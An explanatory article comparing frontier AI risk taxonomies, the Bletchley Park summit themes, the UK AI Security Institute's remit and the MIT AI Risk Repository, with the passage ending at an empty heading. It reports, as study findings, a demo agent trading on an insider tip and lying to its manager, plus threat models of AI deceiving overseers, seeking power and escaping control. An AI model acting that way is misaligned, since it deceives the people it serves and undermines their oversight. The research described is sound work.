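# How frontier AI risks are classified, and the dispute over speculative and present harms

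## What a risk taxonomy sorts, and what "speculative" means

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as ranking search results. This range of uses creates many ways to do harm. A chatbot can leak a stranger's address, a criminal can use it to write better scam emails, and a company may become unable to stop an AI agent it has deployed. Governments, companies and researchers sort these risks into categories. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, for instance, governments discussed misuse, sudden jumps in capability, loss of control and the effects of AI's spread through society.

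A risk taxonomy is a scheme for sorting risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 exist. The choice among them matters in practice because companies test for the risks on their lists, and regulators and funders also work from lists. The choice also divides researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from two overlapping communities. Work in "AI ethics" has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while work in "AI safety" mostly tries to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. Critics of AI safety often call its concerns speculative, and much of the dispute is about that word.

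### Hazard, harm and risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm, such as injury or loss of life. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. International risk management standards use slightly different categories, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). They start from a "risk source", which is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. A hazard is a type of risk source with a harmful property of its own, such as high voltage or a pathogen. An event is a change in circumstances, and consequences follow from it.

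If a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, that ability is a risk source. Someone following the explanation and releasing the virus is an event, and the resulting illness and death are the harm. The risk depends on how likely this chain is and how many people would suffer. In the United States, aviation regulators say the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers of frontier AI mostly work without such figures. They set thresholds for what a model can do and, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, use ability as a proxy for risk. Most entries in an AI risk taxonomy are, strictly speaking, sources, events or harms that still need a probability attached.

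### What the sorting is for

One use of a risk taxonomy is to find gaps in testing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work at the auditing company Eticas, show this with leaks of personal data. Their taxonomy lists three ways a leak can happen: a model repeats something a user typed earlier, reproduces something from its training data, or passes one customer's data to another. Eticas had designed tests for only the first two. Because the third has its own entry, an auditor can see that its tests are missing, which they would probably overlook if the entry read only "privacy".

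Categories also determine who must do what. Eticas links the same leak to seven outside frameworks, including an article of the EU's AI Act, so that one finding can serve as evidence under several sets of rules. Some laws attach duties to the category itself. Ziosi and colleagues warn that under such laws, a system wrongly classified as low-risk may escape the scrutiny it needs, and that companies have a motive to seek that classification.

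The third use is setting priorities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, sorts every risk by both cause and severity. Severity ranges from harm to individuals, through catastrophes affecting roughly a tenth of humanity, to disasters without recovery. Sorting by cause helps people see where to intervene, and sorting by severity helps them decide where scarce money and attention should go first.

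Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning from the risk researchers Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett that taxonomies may give a false sense of completeness where data are lacking.

### Two early lists

About a year before the release of ChatGPT, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. Most of the group worked at the AI company DeepMind. Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

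| Risk area | How the harm arises | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | Stereotypes, exclusionary norms, toxic language, worse performance for some groups |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers private or safety-critical information | Leaking private data, inferring private data, exposing other sensitive information |
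| Misinformation harms | The model gives high probability to false or poor information | False beliefs, bad medical or legal advice, encouragement of unethical acts |
| Malicious uses | A person uses the model to cause harm on purpose | Disinformation, fraud, malicious code, surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A user converses with the model | Over-reliance, exploitation of trust, stereotyped "female" assistants |
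| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental damage, worse jobs and inequality, damage to creative work, unequal access |

The rows mostly group risks by the kind of harm, such as discrimination, lost privacy or false belief. The two exceptions are "malicious uses", which is defined by intent, and "human-computer interaction harms", which is defined by the conversational setting. A false news story therefore belongs in the third row if the model made a mistake and in the fourth if someone deliberately had the model write it, though readers may end up with the same false belief. Weidinger and colleagues settled the scope before sorting the risks, and they left out those they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, so an AI system that escapes human control has no row.

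*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers only risks that could become catastrophic and sorts them by source. Malicious use is the intentional source. Examples include terrorists engineering a pathogen with AI help, someone deliberately releasing an uncontrolled AI agent, and a government using AI for propaganda and surveillance. An "AI race" is a structural source, in which competition pushes armies towards autonomous weapons and companies towards automating labour and neglecting safety, even if nobody wants the outcome. Organisational risks are accidents, such as a laboratory with poor security leaking a model or having it stolen. The last source, "rogue AIs", is internal to the technology and covers systems that pursue a flawed goal to extremes, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive the people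 overseeing them.

Both schemes include lost jobs, but the 2021 list treats them as a harm of automation and the 2023 list as a product of competition. The first would lead a reader to think about workers and wages, and the second about rules that stop firms from racing. Biased hiring software fits clearly only in the 2021 list, while deceptive AI agents fit mainly in the 2023 one. Hendrycks and colleagues still treat everyday harms as part of their subject, arguing that present inequality, disinformation and cyberattacks could grow into catastrophes if AI made them worse.

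### Why one event lands in several categories

*KSAFE-MM* (2026), which introduces an AI safety test built around Korean culture, criticises earlier tests that set 13 scenarios side by side. In these lists, "economic harm" and "fraud" both cover financial damage, and "physical harm" and "illegal activity" both cover violence. "Economic harm" names a result and "fraud" names an act. Every successful fraud involves both, so it fits both labels however precisely they are defined.

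The usual remedy is to ask one question at a time. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) summarises three questions that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used in 2016: did a human or an AI cause the risk, was it intentional, and did it arise before or after deployment? Each event gets one answer to each question rather than a single place in a mixed list.

Categories can overlap even when a scheme sorts by a single principle, because events have more than one cause. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and a person with bad intentions gets hold of it. This episode involves an AI race, an organisational failure and malicious use, which are three of their four sources of risk. Police would probably classify it as malicious use and a security auditor as an organisational failure, and neither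 would be wrong. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) deliberately allows some overlap between its categories. With overlapping categories, a tally may include the same incident twice, and two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with it.

### Four questions inside "speculative"

Sorting risks into "present" and "speculative" is itself a small taxonomy, and it has the same fault. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined an older pair of labels for the same divide, "near-term" and "long-term" issues in AI. They found that writers were running together several things, which they reduced to four dimensions:

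- Capabilities: does the issue concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: are the effects immediate or far in the future?
- Certainty: do people understand the issue fairly well, or is it uncertain?
- Extremity: does the concern extend to effects of every size, or mainly to very large ones?

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone show that even a single author's pair of definitions could switch from one distinction to another. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that need much more advanced AI. These definitions miss issues such as lasting inequality caused by algorithms already in use, whose worst effects may be decades away.

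This confusion has produced arguments in which the two sides address different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that such AI could threaten humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Etzioni had argued about timing, but the real disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

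Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that the dimensions are partly linked, since anyone who looks for very large effects may have to put up with more uncertainty. That is perhaps why a single scale seems natural. It breaks down on cases like the biological one. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Here is that risk beside two more familiar ones:

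| Risk | AI required | When the harm would come | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software disadvantages some applicants | Current | Now, with effects that may last | High | Usually individuals or groups |
| A novice makes a biological weapon with AI help | Current or close to it | Possibly soon | Low | Up to mass death |
| AI far beyond human ability escapes control | Much more advanced | Unknown | Low | Up to extinction |

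People who sort AI risks by date will group AI-assisted biological attacks with hiring software, while those who sort by certainty will group them with runaway AI. Calling the biological risk "speculative" is fair if the word means that nobody has recorded such an attack, but misleading if people take it to mean remote or minor.

"Speculative" is clearest when it refers only to evidence. A speculative risk is then a possible harm that people infer from argument, trends or tests, with no recorded case at the scale feared. A present harm has already happened to identifiable people or institutions. Neither term specifies a date or a level of severity.

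The labels also go out of date. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues marked each of their 21 risks as "observed" or "anticipated", and listed disinformation, fraud and code for cyberattacks as anticipated. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals were using AI for scams and fraud, that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using it in cyber operations, and that its use for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. These three cases don't show that every forecast is sound, but they do show that a risk could be speculative in 2021 without being unlikely to occur by 2026.

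### Three levels of evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI risks uneven, with robust real-world data for some risks and only laboratory studies, modelling and theory for others. This suggests three levels of evidence: recorded harm, demonstration in tests, and inference from argument or trend.

Recorded harm is the strongest evidence that a type of harm can happen, but it is a less reliable guide to how often it happens. Ziosi and colleagues note that many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the cases that drew publicity rather than the most probable or most severe ones. They also cannot include types of accident that have not happened yet.

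A demonstration shows what a system does under set conditions, and changing those conditions can greatly change the result. In the Eticas example, Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results for an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Testers placed email addresses in the text given to the model and then tried to extract them. With no example to follow, the model disclosed none. After one example of a disclosure, it disclosed the address in 51% of trials, and after three examples, in 84%. An average would have hidden how easily the protection failed. This kind of test also doesn't show how many people would try the method outside a laboratory, or what damage would follow.

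Risks that nobody has yet seen or staged have to be inferred. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument about power-seeking AI on three premises: people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, agents under imperfect control are probably easier to build than agents under perfect control, and some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans. They call these premises plausible but not certain. Each can be disputed separately, and the doubts multiply. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all three together about 51%.

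A single risk can involve more than one level of evidence. Tests support the claim that current models can give expert-level laboratory instructions. It is harder to establish whether a novice could act on them, because Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold novices back. The final claim, that an attack could succeed and cause mass casualties, rests on inference.

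## The four risk themes of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK government brought about 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. On the first day, four roundtables each covered one kind of risk: misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Four more discussed what companies, governments and scientists should do. The themes served as an agenda for a day's talks and were less precise than a formal taxonomy. They still mattered, because the UK launched a testing body at the summit with a remit that closely followed them.

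### From two categories to four

The UK government initially planned to focus the summit on only two risks, misuse and loss of control, according to its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Officials acknowledged that AI could also bring misinformation, bias and mass automation, but they thought these were best addressed through existing work within each country and at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

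On 16 October the UK government published the summit programme, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which added sudden advances and societal integration to the risk themes. Four days earlier, participants in an official pre-summit roundtable had asked for more attention to near-term risks. According to the British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), they warned that a focus on "speculative, long-term risks" could undermine public confidence that anyone was dealing with present ones. The new programme gave present harms their own session, though the warning may not have influenced that decision.

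| Theme | Chair | Remit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister | Safety risks from recent and next-generation models, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | "Leaps" in ability as developers scale up models, methods of forecasting them, and implications for future development, including open-source AI |
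| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister | Whether and how very advanced AI could lead to a loss of human control, and tools to monitor and prevent this |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford | Crime and online safety, election disruption, global inequality, and measures that countries are already taking |

### What the roundtables concluded

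The UK government published the conclusions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries that officials had discussed with the chairs. It published them as host and not as its own policy. Each session has a few bullet points without citations, but several of the points are specific enough to check.

On misuse, participants concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. They expected the risk to grow as models became more capable and accessible, and wanted governments to add to the safeguards that companies had begun to build.

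Research from the same period supports the word "slightly". The AI Safety Institute (2024), the testing body the UK launched at the summit, worked with the security company Trail of Bits, whose experts divided a cyberattack into tasks and scored language models on each one. They found that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. In other tests, web search often gave people about the same information as a model, and the models made enough mistakes that they could leave a novice worse off. However, the cyberattack scores were the experts' judgements, and there was no comparison group of people working without a model. "Slightly easier" was therefore an informed estimate of uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person compared with other tools, which nobody had measured directly.

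The estimate is now out of date, at least for cyberattacks. The testing body, which the government has since renamed the AI Security Institute, found that models could complete 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% in 2025. The institute's 2026 update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks, though these networks were small and undefended.

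Participants in the capability roundtable noted that AI could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier, and they thought further surprises were very likely as investment grew. They thought prediction was difficult partly because models can connect to other systems in too many combinations for anyone to anticipate the results before release. Their forecast has held up well, and progress has surprised even people who measure it professionally. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded both trends.

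The loss-of-control roundtable was more reassuring about current systems, which participants described as "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time, and had limited ability to act in the real world. These are weaknesses in the systems rather than methods of controlling them, so the reassurance could last only as long as the weaknesses did, and participants expected future models to improve on all three. They also agreed that current models posed no existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but they lacked the evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and they raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier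 development.

At the summit, the AI Safety Institute presented an AI agent that the research group METR had instructed to steal a student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. In another summit demonstration, by Apollo Research, an agent managing a simulated share portfolio acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. The institute warned that this single example could not show how likely such behaviour was in real use. It also said that people could often catch and fix agents' mistakes because agents were still not very capable.

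Agents have since become much better at long tasks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, while those of mid-2025 completed over 40%. The institute had not yet seen a model try to copy itself to other computers without being told to. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* listed AI agents hacking governments among the subjects dominating the headlines. The description "relatively easily controlled" was fair in 2023, but the reasons for it no longer hold.

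Participants in the society roundtable used stronger language, concluding that known frontier AI posed an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They gave no measure of damage and no date, so nobody can check the claim about democracy as it stands. Their more modest recommendations were to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, test models in the settings where people use them, and give citizens a say.

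Some evidence supported the claim about fairness. For the summit, the AI Safety Institute invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model act as a friend and recommend a career to each. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. The test showed that a model can treat people differently by class, but it did not measure how many real teenagers had received or followed such advice.

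The summaries therefore include one statement that current models "do not present an existential risk" and another that known frontier AI is an existential threat. These are compatible only because "existential" has two meanings. The loss-of-control group was discussing the survival of humanity, and the society group the survival of institutions and rights. US Vice President Kamala Harris also used the word in the second sense in a speech that day, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

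### Where the themes overlap

The four themes classify risks by different criteria. Misuse depends on a person's intentions, and loss of control depends on whether people can still direct a system. Societal integration is about where people use AI. A sudden capability jump can make each of the other three risks larger or harder to foresee, but it is not itself a harm.

In the capability roundtable, participants discussed openly released models, which anyone can download, copy and modify, although the danger they had in mind was misuse. There was some logic to this. If a company unexpectedly finds a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers, it can restrict access, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Participants weighed this risk against the benefits of open models for transparency and research, and asked for more discussion.

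Crime was similarly hard to classify. Fraud, for example, is deliberate, which would make it misuse, but the programme placed crime under societal integration. Suppose users of an open model discover that it can imitate any politician's voice, and a group then uses it to disrupt an election. This case could fall under the misuse roundtable because the group acted on purpose, the capability roundtable because the ability was unexpected and the model was open, and the society roundtable because it covered elections.

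Some risks did not clearly fit any of the four themes. CSIS noted that the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to cover only non-state attackers, although policymakers in Washington were very worried about China. CSIS thought an argument between rivals would have conflicted with the UK's major effort to include China in the summit. Military AI also received little attention. A diplomatic agenda depends partly on what participants are willing to discuss, so it may leave out serious risks.

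### The discussion paper's three headings

A week before the summit, the UK government had sorted the same risks differently. Its discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), published on 25 October, grouped them under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It first listed six "cross cutting risk factors" that could aggravate several risks at once, including the difficulty of testing models, weak commercial incentives for safety and the concentration of market power. The paper discussed surprising capabilities in its chapters on AI progress, as a fact about how the technology develops.

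| Concern | Summit roundtables | Discussion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising new abilities | A theme of their own | Discussed under AI progress |
| Deliberate disinformation | Societal integration, as election disruption | Misuse |
| False information without intent | No explicit place | Societal harms |
| Bias | Societal integration, in the October programme | Societal harms, with a link to misalignment |
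| Openly released models | Capability advances | A cross-cutting factor |

The paper is organized more consistently because it separates conditions that make harm more likely from the harms themselves. Like DeepMind's 2021 list, it also divides false information by intent, so a reader knows whether to look for a culprit or a faulty product.

Officials wrote in the paper that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", since the system is behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, is usually a central worry in arguments about loss of control. The paper's chapter on loss of control also opened with harms that had already occurred. It described recommendation algorithms that increased the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients,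 and called these systems misaligned.

In the paper, the government described two ways of losing control of AI. People might gradually hand over decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes difficult or risky. Alternatively, an AI system might actively reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and enough ability to overcome countermeasures. The first route extends a process that has already begun, while the government called the second "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". A single label therefore covers a present trend and a speculative event, and someone could reasonably accept the first and doubt the second. The paper also recorded the view that focusing on such risks distracts from present harms.

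### Three "particularly pressing" themes

At the end of the summit, the UK, as chair, issued the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It reported that participants had recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". It mentioned societal integration separately, in the next paragraph, as a subject of "substantive discussion".

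The claim about democracy also became weaker overnight. The roundtable summary said that known frontier AI posed risks that "are an existential threat". The chair's statement reported "suggestions" that such risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat", and acknowledged that participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

A later passage in the same statement reported that participants wanted current harms tackled with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks, so the statement did not simply rank one above the other. The government could also defend a narrow focus, since a two-day meeting cannot cover everything and other international bodies were already working on bias and human rights. This argument works only if those bodies have comparable money and access to AI companies. Many unions and civil society groups were unconvinced, and Computer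 Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that they called the event a "missed opportunity".

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The new institute at first covered all four themes. In its launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised work on risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for testing: abilities that criminals or terrorists could exploit, societal impacts, the security of AI systems and their safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

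The institute addressed capability jumps through its mission, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances, rather than through a testing area. This was probably better than making them a separate risk theme, as the summit did, because a team cannot test for surprise without testing the abilities that might be surprising.

Bias had become less prominent in the AI Security Institute's account of its work before the institute took that name. In October 2024 it gave the manipulation of people's beliefs and the safety of AI advice as examples of its work on societal impacts, and did not mention bias. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus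 on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it gained a team on criminal misuse.

Kyle gave two reasons for leaving bias out. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". This reason has some merit, since people disagree about what fairness requires. But the career-advice test had not needed to settle that disagreement. It measured how a model's answers changed with parents' wealth, and others could judge the result. Kyle's second reason was that other parts of the department were handling bias. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) pointed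 to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and to work on AI assurance. As he described them, neither programme involves testing frontier models before release.

The new remit covered both a present harm and a speculative risk. In Munich, Kyle described criminal uses of AI as "real, tangible harms, happening right now", citing attackers who imitated bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million. Kyle also kept loss of human control in the remit, as a possibility the country could not safely ignore. The institute would no longer focus on bias, for which it had published its own evidence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the change for another reason, arguing that the use of frontier models in defence and national security itself carries significant risks.

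The announcement quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". This was largely accurate compared with late 2024. The institute continued to study societal impacts, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered political persuasion and found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. But the remit had changed since the founding paper of 2023, because the institute now explicitly excluded a subject that the paper had explicitly prioritised.

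The institute's categories guide its own research but do not bind AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November 2026 that the institute has no legal power to make developers share their models and relies on the developers' goodwill to test for any of these risks before release.

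## The MIT AI Risk Repository

The Bletchley Park themes grew out of the agenda for a two-day meeting. A research team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland started instead from existing lists of risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and similar frameworks, with two classifications for sorting them.

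The team wanted to fix inconsistent terminology. Some authors use "privacy" for a model's tendency to leak personal details from its training data, and others use it for freedom from government surveillance. A company and a regulator could therefore agree that privacy matters and still test for different things.

### How the team built the database

In April 2024 the researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for frameworks and taxonomies of AI risk. They also followed citations and asked experts what they had missed. This produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the researchers' choices put the most promising records first. The researchers stopped after screening 7,945, when the rest seemed unlikely to be relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

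To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks across several sectors. The team excluded documents that were not in English and taxonomies of a single kind of risk, such as bias. They then copied each risk as the document presented it. According to the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links each risk to quotations and page numbers, so readers can check each entry against its source.

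The team built the classifications using best-fit framework synthesis. They chose an existing scheme, tried to place the extracted risks in it, changed the categories to accommodate whatever did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. This is quicker than creating categories from scratch, but the starting scheme influences the result.

The database has more than doubled in size since its first version, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), which had 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. By April 2025 the team had 1,612 risks from 65 documents, and nine more documents in December 2025 brought the total to 1,725 risks from 74. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit among those nine. The later additions came from recommendations rather than a new search, so the database can miss newer frameworks that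 nobody recommended.

### Why there are two classifications

The researchers had hoped for a single common scheme, but the documents they collected were of two kinds. Some explained how, when or why a risk might arise without naming particular harms, while others listed harms such as discrimination or lost privacy without exploring their causes. Specific harms did not fit into the broad causal categories, which were too vague to be much use alone. The team therefore built one classification for causes and another for hazards and harms, and placed each risk in both where its description allowed.

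The causal classification adapts Yampolskiy's 2016 questions about cause, intent and timing. The shares below come from the repository's April 2025 version, which lists 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

| Factor | Level | Meaning | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 39% |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 41% |
| | Other | Human and AI together, or unclear | 20% |
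| Intent | Intentional | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 34% |
| | Unintentional | An unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | Not clearly specified | 31% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | Before people start using the system | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | After training and deployment | 62% |
| | Other | Both, or not clearly specified | 25% |

"Intentional" is broader here than in ordinary speech because the goal can belong to the AI system. If a system deceives its operators to achieve a goal, the risk counts as both AI-caused and intentional.

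The team began the domain classification with a 2022 successor to DeepMind's 2021 list. The risks that most often did not fit this list concerned unsafe or failing AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. The revised scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains; the first release (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) had 23 subdomains. The last column shows the share of documents in the April 2025 version that mention each subdomain.

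| Domain | Subdomain | What it covers | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment of groups, or unfair portrayal of them | 63% |
| | Exposure to toxic content | Hateful, violent, abusive or otherwise unsafe material | 33% |
| | Unequal performance across groups | Systems that work less well for some people | 17% |
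| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy | Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 59% |
| | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Weaknesses in AI software or hardware that attackers can exploit | 37% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information | Errors that a system produces or spreads inadvertently | 37% |
| | Pollution of the information ecosystem | Personalised falsehoods that erode a shared sense of reality | 16% |
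| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Propaganda, censorship and mass monitoring | 51% |
| | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Malware, autonomous weapons, and biological or chemical weapons | 57% |
| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Cheating, blackmail, impersonation and humiliating images | 40% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust and emotional dependence | 32% |
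| | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing important decisions to AI | 33% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation | Wealth and control gathering in a few hands | 41% |
| | Inequality and worse employment | Lost jobs, poorer work and exploitation | 41% |
| | Devaluation of human effort | AI replacing or cheapening creative and skilled work | 35% |
| | Competitive dynamics | Races that lead to the release of unsafe systems | 21% |
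| | Governance failure | Rules and oversight that lag behind the technology | 30% |
| | Environmental harm | Energy, water, materials and emissions | 38% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals | Goals that conflict with those of designers or users | 48% |
| | Dangerous capabilities | Abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying | 25% |
| | Lack of capability or robustness | Unreliable performance, especially in new conditions | 56% |
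| | Lack of transparency or interpretability | Decisions that people cannot explain or check | 33% |
| | AI welfare and rights | Treatment of AI systems that might be sentient | 3% |
| | Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or cascading failure among AI systems | 5% |

This classification is far more detailed than the three broad classes in the International AI Safety Report, but its domains are only partly based on outcomes. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are conditions that make harm more likely, and the fourth domain groups risks by the intent of the people involved. As a result, some categories overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same project, gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.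 The coders put each entry only in its most relevant subdomain to prevent double counting, so anyone who looks up just one of these two subdomains will miss relevant entries.

### Two cases worked through

Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and the model ranks women below equally qualified men. In a second case, a criminal clones a woman's voice from online videos, then uses it to phone her father and ask for money.

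| | Biased hiring model | Cloned-voice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | Human |
| Intent | Unintentional | Intentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
| Domain | Discrimination and toxicity | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Subdomain | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |

The hiring case could be classified differently, because the coders followed each author's wording and did not add their own account of the cause. If an author wrote that developers had carelessly chosen unrepresentative data, the same risk would be coded as human-caused and pre-deployment, even though the harm to the women would be the same. The coders recorded an AI system as the cause in 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination, and humans in 15%. The subdomain can change too. If the company's software transcribed some applicants' accents badly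 in video interviews, the case would fall under unequal performance across groups.

The voice fraud is easier to classify by cause. Of the entries on fraud, 79% are human-caused, 81% intentional and 93% post-deployment. Its subdomain is harder to choose, because Slattery and colleagues' detailed descriptions mention scams using a loved one's cloned voice under disinformation, and impersonation of a trusted contact under fraud. By their short definitions, the scam is fraud because it is for personal advantage, whereas disinformation aims to manipulate politics, public opinion or behaviour on a large scale. A cloned voice that told thousands of voters the wrong election date would count as disinformation. These categories are best looked up by name, since fraud is number 4.3 in the paper and 4.2 on the website.

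### What authors write about

The two cases illustrate the most common causal patterns in the April 2025 version. Intentional human acts after deployment make up 18% of all risks, and unintended AI behaviour after deployment makes up 15%. The overall balance was almost the same in the 2026 version, with 42% of risks caused by AI, 38% caused by humans, and 62% still arising after deployment.

Existing risk lists are incomplete. In the April 2025 version of the repository, the typical document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most comprehensive covered 19. A company that relied on one typical list could overlook two-thirds of the subdomains. Slattery and colleagues suggest using all 24 as a checklist in design reviews and audits. The database supports this use well, because one credible mention is enough to put a risk on a checklist.

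Slattery and colleagues' advice to regulators is weaker. They suggest training requirements for risks that authors attribute to human decisions, and technical standards for those attributed to AI systems. But the hiring case shows how much the attribution depends on phrasing. A discriminatory model may need better engineering, different data or a manager who checks its recommendations, and the label "AI" does not help a regulator choose among them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, which their scheme simplifies.

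### What the counts leave out

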